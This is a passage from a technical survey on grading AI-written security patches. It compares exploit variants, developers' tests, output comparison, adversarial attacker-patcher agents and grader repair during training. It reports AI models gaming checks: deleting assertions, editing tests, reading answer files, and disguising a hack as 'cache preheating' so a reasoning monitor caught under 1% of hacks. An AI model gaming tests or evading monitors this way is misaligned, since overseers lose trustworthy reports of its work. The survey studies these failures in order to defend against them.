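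The researchers ran ConcFuzz, a directed fuzzer, on the vulnerable program for ten minutes, then ran an ordinary fuzzer for another ten. An ordinary fuzzer given a single PoC can stop at once or do no better than if it started from nothing, so they mutated the PoC into up to ten starting inputs and set the fuzzer to continue after a crash. It still found a median of only 4 new variants per vulnerability, compared with 33 for ConcFuzz.

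They then ran every input on both the vulnerable program and the one with the reference patch, and sorted the inputs by the results.

| Vulnerable program | Program with the reference patch | Class of input |
|---|---|---|
| sanitizer error | no error | crashing |
| no error | no error | benign |

An input that crashes the program with the reference patch belongs to neither class. To pass the security check, a patched program must run on all the crashing inputs without a sanitizer error. It may reject or process them, since both are safe.

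Variants are also useful where no sanitizer can help. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, built them for 116 vulnerabilities in software connected with language models. They kept a variant only if it worked on the affected version and the fixed version blocked it. One of the vulnerabilities allowed HTML written by a model to run scripts in the chat interface ChuanhuChatGPT. An agent's patch neutralised the HTML in the loop that normally converts messages and blocked three of the variants. But the program returns early when a message is already wrapped in HTML, so an attack wrapped this way skipped the new code and still worked. The patch would have passed a test that replayed only the three blocked variants. The official fix restored the filtering at the point of display, which every message passes through.

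When the reference patch is incomplete, the rule for keeping variants discards the attacks that the patch misses. Suppose the reference is the 2016 check in plexus-utils. The entry `../target_EVIL/f` works against both the original program and the patched one, so the rule discards it. The remaining variants are attacks that the incomplete fix stops, so any patch with the same gap will pass them all. *PatchBench* reduced this risk by inspecting every reference patch by hand, which is slow.

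Directed fuzzing may also never find an entirely different route to the same flaw, because its variants cluster around the PoC's path. And variants provide little information about *B*, since a patch that deletes the vulnerable feature will usually stop all of them.

### Developers' tests and the PHP case

The PHP bug in `range()`, which an over-strict patch stopped at the cost of rejecting valid calls, shows what a developer's test can add. Yu and colleagues trace the crash to some arithmetic. PHP gives each endpoint a type number, which is 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. If either number is 6 or more, the caller may want a range of characters, and the code decides whether both endpoints are strings by adding the two numbers:

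`if (start_type + end_type < 2*IS_STRING)`

`IS_STRING` is 6, so a sum below 12 sends the call to the code for numeric ranges. But a floating-point number and an array add up to exactly 12. PHP then treats both as strings and crashes. The developers replaced the sum with a direct comparison:

`if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)`

The over-strict patch left the faulty sum alone and put its check just before the line that reads the strings.

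The developers' new test calls `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the output with the expected result. PHP should convert the string to a number and return a list of ten numbers, from 9.9 down to about 0.9. With the over-strict patch, the call produces an error message instead.

According to the test's title, `range(9.9, '0')` also used to crash PHP, so the call belongs to both *V* and *B*. (The type numbers above would add up to 11, which is safe, so PHP must classify a string such as `'0'` differently from ordinary text.) Exploit replay would only show that the call no longer crashes, whereas the developers' test also checks the answer.

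The benchmark that Yu and colleagues built, PVBench, has 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects, each with tests of this kind. How the tests work depends on the program:

- In 11 projects, the test feeds an input to the program and compares the output with a stored copy. For the image-metadata tool Exiv2, this includes the exact error text and exit code.
- In four libraries, the test is a short program that calls the library and checks each result along the way. The bug-triggering call in the data-storage library HDF5 must return a failure code instead of crashing.
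- In five projects, mostly interpreters, the test is a script that checks itself. Python's `sys.remote_exec(0, None)` once crashed the interpreter, and the test now requires it to raise a `TypeError`.

Three repair systems (PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent) each attempted every vulnerability five times with each of two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 2,952 patches that passed the usual three conditions, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' tests. The failure rate ranged from 32% to 50% across the six combinations of system and model. Yu and colleagues attribute 54% of the failures to violations of the program's specification, as in PHP, and 41% to a misidentified root cause. The 41% figure is less reliable because they counted a root cause as misidentified if the patch changed a different function from the developers' patch, which a sound fix can also do.

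The failures were unevenly spread across vulnerabilities. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, some patches passed the usual conditions, but all of those patches failed the developers' tests. Zhang found the same pattern in some groups of short Python exercises. Rewarding patches for passing exploit replay on such vulnerabilities would reinforce only patches that fail the developers' tests.

Yu and colleagues also compared the 1,702 patches that passed the developers' tests with the official fixes. They judged 74.4% semantically equivalent, which by their strict definition means that the patch changes the same function and needs the same amount of computation as the official fix. Another 15.5% worked but were slower or harder to follow. The remaining 10.1% were wrong. Some of these allocated far more memory than the program needed, so that an out-of-range access would be harmless. Others removed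 an assertion, which is a check that stops a program when something that should be impossible has happened, or changed a variable just before the assertion so that it would pass. If all these judgments are right, 48% of the patches that passed the usual conditions were wrong, rather than 42%.

The main limitation of developers' tests is that they are often missing. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, Gatti Pinheiro (2026) planned to base CVE-Bench, a benchmark of 20 Python vulnerabilities, on the maintainers' own tests, but found that many fixes ship without any. Gatti Pinheiro therefore had Claude Sonnet write the tests from the security advisory, the original code and the fix, and kept a test if it failed before the fix and passed after it.

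### Comparing output with a fixed program

Output comparison gets its expected answers by running the program with the reference patch, so nobody has to write them by hand. *PatchBench* does this with benign inputs. The researchers changed each project's fuzzing harness, the small program that passes inputs to the code under test, so that it records the code's output, whether decoded values, parsed objects, generated files or a library's return values. A patch fails if its recorded output differs from the reference patch's on any benign input.

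Some programs give different results from one run to the next, so the researchers ran the reference version three times and dropped any input whose result changed. Fuzzers also produce many invalid inputs, and learning that two programs both reject the same invalid input is of little use. When all of a project's inputs were invalid, a script placed the fuzzer's bytes inside the smallest file that the parser would accept, such as a minimal description of a molecule for the chemistry library RDKit.

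Agents' patches must also cause no new sanitizer errors on benign inputs and pass the unit tests that the reference version passes. On average, 95.7% of attempts met the sanitizer condition, 79.9% passed the unit tests and 75.5% matched the recorded output. Patches therefore changed the program's behavior on benign inputs more often than they introduced new memory errors.

The unit tests and the output check overlap, so the researchers removed the output check to measure what it adds. Without it, the share of tasks counted as solved rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points, with a range of 4.7 to 11.3 across agents. The researchers then read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that every one was wrong. Fifteen changed the wrong part of the program, and three added a check so broad that the program rejected valid input.

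A manual review found that 7.1% of the accepted patches from Codex and 6.8% of those from Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, left the root cause partly unfixed. These patches altered the program's state in ways that none of the fuzzed inputs exercised. Longer fuzzing might find some of these cases, but no fuzzer is guaranteed to reach every relevant path.

*PatchBench* also has a gap in its output comparison, which covers only inputs that did not crash the vulnerable program. In the PHP case, a call like `range(9.9, '0')` did crash it, so a patch that makes the call return an error message would pass the security check, and only the unit tests could reject this over-strict patch. Comparing output on crashing inputs as well would catch it, but would also fail patches whose only difference is how they reject a malicious file.

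### Looking inside the program

AutoPatchBench, an earlier benchmark that Meta released in April 2025, compares programs at a finer level. It has 136 vulnerabilities found by fuzzing. A patch must first pass ten minutes of new fuzzing. A debugger then stops the patched program and the developers' fixed version at a matching point and compares their internal values.

The two patches may change different functions, so the method has to find a matching point at which to compare them. It lists the chains of function calls that lead to each changed function and looks for the nearest function that the chains share. It then compares arguments, return values and local variables one level above that function. It runs each input three times and ignores values that vary between runs, along with any field whose name contains "build" or "time". For some vulnerabilities, there was nothing to compare because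 the PoC never reached the chosen points in the developers' version.

Security experts reviewed 44 Llama 4 Maverick patches that had passed the fuzzing and judged only five correct. The comparison accepted all five and rejected 32 of the 39 wrong ones. That makes it a useful filter, but correct patches were so rare that 7 of the 12 it accepted were wrong.

Five correct patches are also too few to show that the method accepts good fixes. A check that wrongly rejected a third of good fixes would still accept all five about 13% of the time. *PatchBench* raises the general objection that two programs can behave identically while holding different values inside. Yu and colleagues describe two such fixes in the Python interpreter. When the interpreter failed partway through building a list of items, its clean-up code went through the whole list, including items it had never filled in. The developers'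 fix records how many items are ready, and an AI system's fix marks every item as empty at the start. Both prevent the crash and give the same error message, so comparing their output would show no difference, but a debugger that looked inside the routine at the moment of failure would find different values.

Comparing only the output avoids such false alarms, though it misses damage that never reaches the output. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), the newest public leaderboard for this work, takes the same approach as *PatchBench*. It replays the PoC and then checks that the patched program gives the same output as the maintainers' version on hidden inputs. It limits its patching track to 56 tasks that it can grade reliably this way. In one published example, from the smart-card software OpenSC, three models passed with small changes to one file, whereas the maintainers had changed two other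 files to enforce a broader rule. Matching output on the hidden inputs does not show whether the small changes are enough.

### Rejecting fixes that work

All these methods can fail a correct patch because its author made a different choice from the maintainers. These errors get less attention than undeserved passes, perhaps because a failure looks like the model's mistake and few people read failed patches.

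In May 2026, Gatti Pinheiro reported that five of CVE-Bench's tests had rejected valid alternative fixes. Correcting those tests raised the five models' solve rates by 3 to 7 percentage points, to between 32% and 50%. The benchmark had therefore been rejecting somewhere between 6% and 22% of the fixes it now accepts from each model. The ranking stayed the same, but some differences between model families became statistically significant. All five faulty tests had met the standard requirement of failing on the vulnerable code and passing on the official fix. That requirement doesn't prevent tests from rejecting valid alternatives, because a test that accepted only an exact copy of the official fix would also meet it.

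Ordinary bug fixes provide more examples. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that uses the reference patches to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying raw bytes. The official fix happens to cut the displayed text off at 42 characters, although the bug report mentions no limit and the function's default is 240. A generated test required the 42-character limit, so it rejected other correct fixes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that the developers of SWE-ABS found added tests of this kind in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them before their main evaluation. The review notes that this figure measures the share of tasks with a flawed test, not the share of valid patches rejected.

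Maintainers' own tests can be just as overspecified. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used two AI judges to flag SWE-bench tasks whose tests would fail some reasonable fix. On flagged tasks, 90% of the 2,434 failing patches failed only the tests for the fix, compared with 51% of the 812 failing patches on tasks that neither judge flagged. Overspecified tests would produce this pattern, but so would incomplete fixes. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers had a model loosen the tests and then graded the failed patches again. They accepted a loosened test suite only if it still failed the unfixed program, passed the reference fix and passed every patch that had passed before.

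Correct patches sometimes fail because of a fault in the grader rather than because of what the tests require. Le and colleagues saw this happen when the agent had added its own test to a file and the grader could not then insert the developers' test into the same file. *Decided or Open?* (2026) proposes a way to measure such faults without new test runs. Models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and an exact copy must pass if the grading is fair, so the share of copies recorded as failures estimates how often the grader is wrong. This method will not detect an overspecified test, however, because a copy of the developers' fix makes all the same choices as the original.

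The effect of wrongly rejecting correct fixes during training depends on what else the test rejects. In the small model of training, rejecting correct fixes adds to *k*, the share of reward they lose, while rejecting overfitted fixes adds to *d*, the share those lose. A test that fails 10% of correct patches but catches 40% of overfitted ones still lowers the share of wrong patches. But these averages can hide problems on single tasks. If a test accepts only the maintainers' choice, a code model that solves the problem differently will earn nothing on that task, however often its fix is correct, and training will push it to guess or remember what the maintainers did.

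Ma and colleagues guard against this by keeping a functionality test only if it passes on both the vulnerable and the fixed version. Such a test cannot depend on a choice that the official patch introduced. One of these tests caught a faulty patch that an agent wrote for LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting language models to data. An attacker could get a model to write a database command, `ATTACH`, that creates files. The agent's patch blocked dangerous words, so it also refused harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach". But the rule would discard the PHP test, because the vulnerable version crashed on that call. As a result, no test checks the answers to legitimate requests that used to crash.

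### Tests written for a particular patch

TestJack, the auditing method of Yao and colleagues, separates deciding what a test should require from confirming that the test is right. An AI agent reads the task description and a patch that has already passed, looks for requirements the patch may violate, and writes a test for each. If the reference solution passes a test and the patch fails it, a second agent judges whether the task description calls for the behaviour it tests, without using the reference solution. In the pytest case, the second agent should reject the test for 42 characters because the task description doesn't ask for that limit.

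The second step matters a great deal in ordinary code. Yao and colleagues cite PatchDiff, an earlier method that looks for any difference in behaviour from the reference. Reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined as incorrect, and could not tell whether most of them were right or wrong. In *PatchBench*, by contrast, all 18 of the Codex patches that differed only in output were wrong. One likely reason is that a repair to a memory error should not change how the program handles harmless inputs, so correct repairs have few ways to differ, while a new feature or a vague bug report allows many more correct behaviours.

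Across five general coding benchmarks, TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%). The rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long tasks. Writing tests after seeing a patch made a large difference, as tests that SWE-ABS had generated in advance caught only 9.9% of the attempts TestJack rejected on three of the benchmarks.

Auditing every attempt separately is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried auditing a few attempts per task and running the resulting tests on the rest. This found 72.4% of the failures that the full audit found, at about 15% of the cost. It also rejected many attempts that the full audit had accepted; only 49.2% of its rejections matched the full audit's. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to vague task descriptions, because a test based on one debatable reading is then applied to every attempt. These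 figures measure agreement between two versions of one method, not accuracy, and none of the five benchmarks is about security. The requirement is usually clearer for a vulnerability, but a fix can still either reject malicious input or repair it.

### Where the patch makes its change

The location of a patch's changes is another clue, and checking it requires no test inputs. In *RootSink*, Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,341 records of C and C++ flaws, most of them with a crash site and a candidate location for the cause. To find the candidate locations, they split each developers' fix into blocks of changed lines, applied each block alone to the vulnerable program, and replayed the PoC. In 1,275 cases, a single block stopped the crash.

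Sijwali and colleagues call the result a "tested repair site" and warn that it may not be the defect. Exploit replay determines which block counts, so a block that only guards the crash site would qualify as easily as the real repair. Of 1,162 such sites inside a known function, 234 lie within five lines of the crash. Two raters, neither a security specialist, examined 53 sites without knowing how the dataset had classified them. One judged 68% to be the defect and the other 92%. Sijwali and colleagues also compared 22 of their sites with the hand-made reference patches from *PatchBench*. Eight were in or near a function that the reference patch changes, six were elsewhere in the same file, and eight were in other files.

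A developer could use such labels to pick out suspicious patches for review, or to train a model to consider more than the crash. They would make a poor pass-or-fail test, because a patch in the right place can still implement the rule incorrectly, as the 2016 check did, and one in the wrong place can be sound if every harmful route passes through it.

### A new vulnerability with no reference patch

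A newly reported flaw has no developer's test and no fixed program to supply the right output. Yu and colleagues leave writing tests for such flaws from scratch to future work.

A directed fuzzer can still help, because it needs only the vulnerable program and the PoC. A good patch should stop most of the crashes the fuzzer finds. Some of those crashes will come from unrelated bugs, though, and without a fixed version to sort them, somebody must compare the sanitizer reports to decide which ones count. In P2PATCH, Iranmanesh and colleagues instead look for new exploits against the patched program itself.

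For *B*, *PatchBench* suggests comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one on inputs that never crashed it. That would expose patches that delete a feature or refuse valid files, but it would also flag every other change in behaviour, including those a correct fix has to make. In mruby, for example, the compiler bug that causes the crash can also silently produce wrong answers, and a patch that corrected them would appear to have broken something.

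Sijwali and colleagues offer a cruder but more robust check. For 377 of their records, the grader also runs a stored collection of ordinary inputs and measures how much of the program's code they reach. It can withhold the reward if a patch reduces this coverage to below 90% of its previous level. A small legitimate change in behaviour would barely affect coverage, whereas a patch that rejected all input would sharply reduce it. The check would miss a patch that runs the same code but gives wrong answers.

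| Signal | What it requires | What it catches | What it misses or wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit variants | PoC, fuzzing harness, reference patch for sorting | Guards that fit only the PoC's path | Distant routes, gaps shared with the reference, lost features |
| Developer's tests | Maintainers who added a test with their fix | Wrong answers on inputs close to the flaw | Untested inputs; may reject valid alternatives |
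| Output comparison | Reference patch, benign inputs, repeatable output | Deleted features, overbroad checks, changed results | Code that the inputs never reach; may reject harmless differences |
| Tests written for each patch | Task description, reference solution, an AI audit of every patch | Defects peculiar to one patch | Defects the auditor does not suspect; may reject patches where the task is vague |
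| Labelled repair sites | Developers' fix, PoC | Patches far from the likely cause | Wrong conditions in the right place; may reject sound fixes elsewhere |
| Comparison with the vulnerable program | Benign inputs only | Deleted features, overbroad checks | Remaining exploits; may reject needed changes in behaviour |

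## Searching for a new exploit against each patch

Accepting a patch as a fix amounts to claiming that no input in *V* still does harm, and one working exploit disproves that claim. A good way to find one is to attack the patched program itself, because a fixed set of variants was made before the patch and can't be aimed at its particular mistakes.

Counterexample-guided synthesis, an established way of generating programs automatically, works on the same principle. A generator proposes a program, and a checker looks for an input on which the program breaks its specification. If the checker finds one, the generator must propose a program that handles that input and all the earlier ones. If the checker proves that no such input exists, the program is correct.

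Iranmanesh and colleagues modelled their repair system, P2PATCH, on this method, but their checker is a language-model agent with a limited budget, so a failed search does not prove that a patch has no gap. A failed search is stronger evidence the more often the agent finds gaps that exist. If 45% of patches have a gap and the agent finds half of those gaps, 29% of the patches that pass its search still have one.

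### How P2PATCH works

In P2PATCH, an attacking agent and a patching agent take turns, while a control program runs every exploit and determines the result. The process starts from a description of the vulnerability, which gives the type of weakness, the suspect lines of code and, where known, how an attacker's input reaches them. The description leaves out the CVE number, the official fix and any published exploit, and the agents have no web access.

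1. The attacking agent turns the description into a PoC. The control program accepts it only if it works on the vulnerable program, and after three failed attempts the run ends without a patch.
2. The patching agent sees the PoC and edits the code to block it, with up to two corrections.
3. The attacking agent studies the patch and looks for a different exploit of the same weakness.
4. If the new exploit works, it goes on a permanent list and the patching agent must block it too. Steps 3 and 4 run up to four times, but stop as soon as the attacking agent has no exploit to offer or offers one that fails.
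5. The control program replays the list and runs regression tests. A failed test counts against the patch only if a fresh run on the original program shows that the patch caused it.

For plexus-utils, the list might begin with `../escape.txt` and gain an entry that leads to the sibling directory.

Although the list is described as permanent, in each round the control program checks the patch against only the newest exploit and the original PoC. It replays the others at the end, and if any of them works, it rejects the patch without allowing another correction. If the regression tests then lead to a further edit, the published algorithm rechecks only the original PoC, so the edit could reopen a path that one of the other exploits had used. Replaying the whole list after the last edit would catch this.

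Every run of an exploit ends in one of three verdicts: reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. An inconclusive run helps neither agent, because counting it as blocked could let a patch pass by breaking the build, and counting it as reproduced would make every timeout look like a security flaw.

The reward in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* does the opposite and gives full security credit even if no attack ran properly, because false alarms would repeatedly punish correct code and push the model towards overcautious programs that do less. That concern is reasonable, but in patch training the same rule would reward a model for breaking the attacks' test harness.

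The attacking agent could also win by weakening the program until an exploit worked, and the patching agent could win by deleting the exploits. To prevent this, the control program saves a copy of the product code before each attack and undoes any change the attacking agent makes to it. It also saves the exploits before each repair and undoes any change the patching agent makes to them. Two reviewers then read each patch that passes, without knowing which model or method produced it, and look for lost features, weakened security checks and tampering with tests.

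### Exploits that neither agent has seen

Because the patching agent has seen every exploit on the list, Iranmanesh and colleagues scored the final patches with separate exploits. They wrote these by hand, finished them before scoring, and kept them from both agents. They sorted these exploits by what the official fix does to them:

- A fix-closed exploit works on the vulnerable program but not on the officially fixed one. There are 324 of these, at least one for each of the 101 vulnerabilities in the benchmark.
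- A residual exploit works on both, so it demonstrates a gap in the official fix. There are 66, covering 40 of the vulnerabilities.

The usual rule for keeping variants discards residual exploits. A patch that blocks them does better than the maintainers' fix, at least on those paths. They are also more open to dispute, because no official fix confirms that the behaviour is a flaw, but the later history of the projects supports many of them. Of the 23 gaps whose outcome the researchers could determine, maintainers had since closed 14, after a median of just over two years, and the other nine were still open when the researchers reported them.

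### What the attacks add

The benchmark has 60 vulnerabilities in Java and 41 in C or C++. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles, the attacking agent found 68 working exploits after patches had blocked the original PoC, with at least one in 41 of the 101 runs. In rounds one to four, it succeeded in 41%, 37%, 53% and 50% of the runs that reached that round, so later patches were no harder to get past than the first, though only eight runs reached the fourth round.

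Some of these exploits may be near-copies of earlier ones. The control program rejects an exploit that repeats an earlier command, but only the prompt requires the exploit to take a substantially different path. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore call 41% an upper limit on the share of runs with a distinct new exploit. But a near-copy that works still shows that the patch was incomplete.

They compared the full system with a single repair attempt from the same description and with a version that has the proof-of-concept exploit but no further attacks. The table gives the average share of held-out exploits that the final patch blocks. A run without an accepted patch counts as zero.

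| Method | Fix-closed exploits blocked (%) | Residual exploits blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no PoC | 78.1 | 42.1 |
| With a PoC | 80.9 | 47.1 |
| With a PoC and repeated attacks | 84.7 | 62.5 |

The gain from the PoC alone could easily be chance (*p* = 0.29 for fix-closed exploits and 0.50 for residual ones). This is partly because two runs never produced the required PoC and so ended without a patch. The gain from the attacks is much less likely to be chance (*p* = 0.002 and 0.016). The attacks improved the fix-closed score on ten vulnerabilities and the residual score on seven, and did not lower either score on any vulnerability. Most of the residual gain came in the first two rounds, and the fourth added nothing.

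The PoC made the patch worse in one case, the Java library Hutool, which had a flaw much like the one in plexus-utils. A patch written without a PoC blocked four of the five fix-closed exploits, whereas P2PATCH fixed only the path its PoC used and blocked one of the five. The attacking agent found no way past this narrow patch, so the patching agent did not widen it.

Of the 98 accepted patches, 22 let through at least one fix-closed exploit. The four-round limit cut short only four of the searches. The other 94 ended with nothing found, so at least 18 of them missed a known gap. The true number is probably higher, since the held-out exploits don't cover all of *V* either.

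The full system cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt. It did better on fix-closed exploits for 17 vulnerabilities, worse for three and the same for 81, so each net improvement cost about $12 extra. That is cheap for a widely used library. But the comparison doesn't show how well repeated single attempts would do on the same budget, for instance if the agent wrote four patches and a reviewer chose among them.

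### Other models and earlier repair systems

Iranmanesh and colleagues also ran the full system with three other models, each of which played both roles.

| Model | Accepted patches (of 101) | Runs with a new exploit (%) | Fix-closed blocked (%) | Residual blocked (%) | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 100 | 47 | 92.1 | 79.5 | $2.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 41 | 84.7 | 62.5 | $2.09 |
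| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94 | 35 | 82.1 | 60.8 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 66 | 31 | 59.4 | 40.0 | $0.16 |

All four models often produced patches that blocked the PoC but not the next attack. The rates can't be used to rank the models as attackers, because each model attacked its own patches, and one that writes weak patches gives itself easier targets. GPT-5.6-luna scored low mostly because human reviewers rejected 26 of its completed patches. The patches they accepted blocked 90.9% of the fix-closed exploits. Only Haiku also made single attempts for comparison, so the gain from repeated attacks is unknown for the other three models.

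The held-out exploits can score any patch, including those from earlier repair systems. LoopRepair reported patches for 30 of 40 shared vulnerabilities, and each patch had passed a replay of a single crashing input. On the 39 vulnerabilities that could be scored, only ten of its patches blocked every fix-closed exploit. LoopRepair averaged 32.5%, while P2PATCH averaged 93.0% on the same vulnerabilities. SAN2PATCH scored 60.8% against P2PATCH's 92.2%, and PatchAgent scored 83.6% against P2PATCH's 92.9%.

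All these systems ran on Haiku, but they started from different evidence. Repeated attacks can't explain most of the difference from LoopRepair or SAN2PATCH, because Claude Code averaged 85.7% on the 41 C and C++ vulnerabilities in a single attempt. Using a general coding agent with a good description of the flaw probably explains more of the difference.

### Correcting the grader during training

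Training can treat an undeserved pass as a counterexample to the grader. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) let a model exploit its graders and corrected the graders while it learned. Their tasks are ordinary Python problems, not vulnerabilities. The main set has 256 tasks with eight kinds of planted weakness, such as editable tests and answer files left in the workspace. The four-billion-parameter model had first learned from 8,000 honest solutions and 3,000 cheating ones.

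Five detectors examine the attempts that pass. They look for:

- changes to tests or test settings;
- reads of data files or environment variables that a solution shouldn't need;
- interference with the comparison of answers, or an early exit that looks like success;
- results that change when the code runs in a clean environment;
- disagreement between passing attempts at the same task on five new inputs.

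The last detector needs no reference solution, because if two programs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong. All five detectors rely on what the code does rather than on the model's written reasoning, because if candid reasoning led to faster repairs, the model would gain by hiding its intentions.

When a detector fires, a larger model proposes a change to the grader, such as locking the test files, moving the answers out of reach or adding a test. The change takes effect only if the task description and existing scored tests remain intact, every attempt that triggered the repair now fails, and the reference solution and earlier honest solutions still pass.

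The last two gates together protect against false alarms. If a detector flags a correct solution, a repair can pass these gates only by making that solution fail while other correct solutions still pass. This is impossible if the tests give every correct solution the same result. But an overspecified test, like the one that required a 42-character limit in pytest, fails some correct solutions and passes others, so it could get through. In two of the training runs, correct solutions triggered 448 repair jobs, and the gates rejected every proposed change.

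The attempt that exposed the weakness keeps its reward. Lu and colleagues chose this because penalising only detected hacks favours hacks that look innocent. When they penalised attempts that a monitoring model flagged as suspicious from the reasoning and code, the model being trained learned to describe reading the answer file as "cache preheating", and the monitor soon caught fewer than 1% of hacks. After a repair, the same hack earns nothing, so it scores below average in any group that also contains a correct solution, and training makes it rarer.

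| Countermeasure | Reward hacking over the whole run (%) | Held-out tasks solved within eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 21.7 |
| Penalty from a monitor that reads reasoning and code | 39.6 | 24.2 |
| Penalty from the execution-based detectors | 0.14 | 38.3 |
| No learning from flagged attempts | 0.23 | 40.0 |
| Graders repaired before training | 0.05 | 41.7 |
| Graders repaired during training | 0.06 | 46.7 |

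The fall from 36.9% to 0.06% is probably due mostly to good detection, since three other methods in the table did about as well. Repair during training stands out for how many held-out tasks the model learned to solve. The execution-based penalty zeroed more than ten times as many correct solutions as real hacks, for example slow solutions that ran out of time in the clean environment. Each method was run only once, with the same random seed, so the gaps of five to eight points among the better methods need to be replicated. Both repair methods in the table also copied each successful repair to similar tasks. Without copying, repair before training fixed only nine tasks and barely reduced hacking.

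A smaller experiment more closely resembles overfitted security fixes. It used 32 tasks with secure graders but only two or three test cases each. In one task, the correct answer is 1 for the inputs 3 and 7, the only tested numbers of the form 2*ᵏ* − 1. The model returned 1 for every number of that form, which is wrong for 15. The first four detectors miss this because the program doesn't access anything it shouldn't. Adding the comparison between attempts led to 88 test additions and cut the rate of undeserved passes from 22.3% to 2.1%. The share of held-out tasks solved within eight attempts rose from 31.7% to 35.0%, well within the margin of error.

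A similar comparison might work for security patches. If 16 attempts to fix plexus-utils differ in how they handle an archive entry that leads to a sibling directory, that entry is worth examining. But Lu and colleagues took the right answers for their new tests from the reference solution, and a new vulnerability doesn't have one.

The gate that requires the triggering attempts to fail is a form of exploit replay in which the grader is the patched program, so a narrow repair could pass it and leave a similar hack open. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes this happening in simulated rules for areas such as drug patents and credit cards. Over 100 rounds of closing loopholes, models kept finding more, because many of the repairs addressed the wording of an exploit and left its mechanism intact. Lu and colleagues probably avoided this because most of their repairs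 were structural, such as putting the answers out of reach, which works however a model tries to read them.

Repair also needs to start early. When Lu and colleagues started repairing graders only after a model had learned to hack, its hacking rate on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but it still hacked in 85.7% of attempts on held-out tasks with unrepaired graders.

### Whether a patcher can overfit to its attacker

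A patching model trained against an attacking model is rewarded for defeating that attacker, which isn't quite the same as closing *V*. This does little damage within a single P2PATCH run, since the repeated attacks never lowered a held-out score. But training repeats the contest thousands of times, and an attacker that never changes becomes a fixed test that removes only the overfitted fixes it can break.

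*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* reports how far an attacking model's verdicts can diverge from actual security, even without training. In one setup, the attacking model wrote security tests and their expected results, and a coding model revised its programs over five rounds to pass them. The share of programs judged secure by these tests rose by 11.8 percentage points, but the share that passed the benchmark's hidden tests for both functionality and security fell by 1.7 points. When the attacking model wrote only the attacks and a separate checker judged their outcomes, the two shares rose by 33.3 and 25.2 points, respectively. The checker also discards attacks that fake success, for instance by replacing the function they are meant to attack.

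Writing new attacks for every attempt would make it harder for a model to specialise against a fixed set, but it would be expensive. One of Lu and colleagues' main training runs contains 40,960 attempts, so P2PATCH's extra cost of $1.64 per vulnerability would add about $67,000. That figure includes the cost of corrections, which training would not need. Reusing each new exploit against every other patch in the same group would be cheaper.

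### Training attacker and defender together

An attacker that learns alongside the patcher could keep finding the patcher's new mistakes. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a defender that reviews patches instead of writing them. The attacking model hides a known type of weakness in a working patch and earns a reward only if a real exploit succeeds and the reviewer misses the weakness. On unfamiliar applications, a reviewer trained against a learning attacker reached 64.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Training against an attacker that didn't learn gave 60.8%, and ordinary fine-tuning on security data gave 59.3%.

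A single attacker and reviewer tended to settle on one strategy and stop learning, so Pahwa and colleagues trained four of each and regularly replaced the weakest. They also found that the reviewer's reward keeps rising if the attacker stops improving. Because a rising reward doesn't show that security is improving, they measured progress against attackers from outside the training run.

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two models together, one that writes short functions and one that writes tests to break them. They kept the models separate because a single model in both roles can write easy tests for its own code. The test writer is shown the code it attacks, and the correct answers for its tests come from a reference solution. The smallest coding model scored 72.7% on the HumanEval+ benchmark when the test writer could see the code and 68.7% when it couldn't.

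The system also keeps a list of tests that earlier programs failed. Unlike P2PATCH's list, this one drops a test once the model passes it. Without the list, the score fell to 69.7%, and Wang and colleagues say that the coding model lost what it had learned earlier while overfitting to the latest attacks. However, the score on another benchmark, MBPP+, rose slightly without the list.

Training against a test writer that also learns helped only slightly here. Averaged over three benchmarks, the smallest model scored 56.95% with the learning test writer and 56.23% with fixed tests written by people. It scored 56.75% with fixed tests from the trained test writer, so most of the gain came from better tests rather than from changing the tests during training.

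Other work trains one model both to plant bugs and to repair them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports better results from this than from training on either task alone. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) found that the planted bugs can become unrealistic when unit tests are the only source of reward, so it keeps them close to a reference set of bugs. An attacker model rewarded only for success could similarly drift towards exploits no real attacker would use.

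Training an exploit writer against a patch writer also requires a rule for when a new exploit counts as the same vulnerability. Large C and C++ programs have many unrelated ways to crash, and if they all counted, the patcher would lose reward for bugs it was never asked to fix. The rule in *MiMo-V2.6*, which accepts only a crash that matches the original report, would prevent this. But it would reject some of the most useful exploits against a patch, such as inputs that get past a guard by crashing the program somewhere else. P2PATCH relies largely on instructions in the attacking agent's prompt, which is risky in training because the attacking model would get more reward by interpreting them loosely.

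## Protecting the grader and judging what tests miss

Every test described so far is reliable only if the model can't change the result or look up the fix. If it can do either, stronger tests don't help, because the model can edit a strong test as easily as a weak one, and a copied fix passes both.

### Keeping the grader and the answers out of reach

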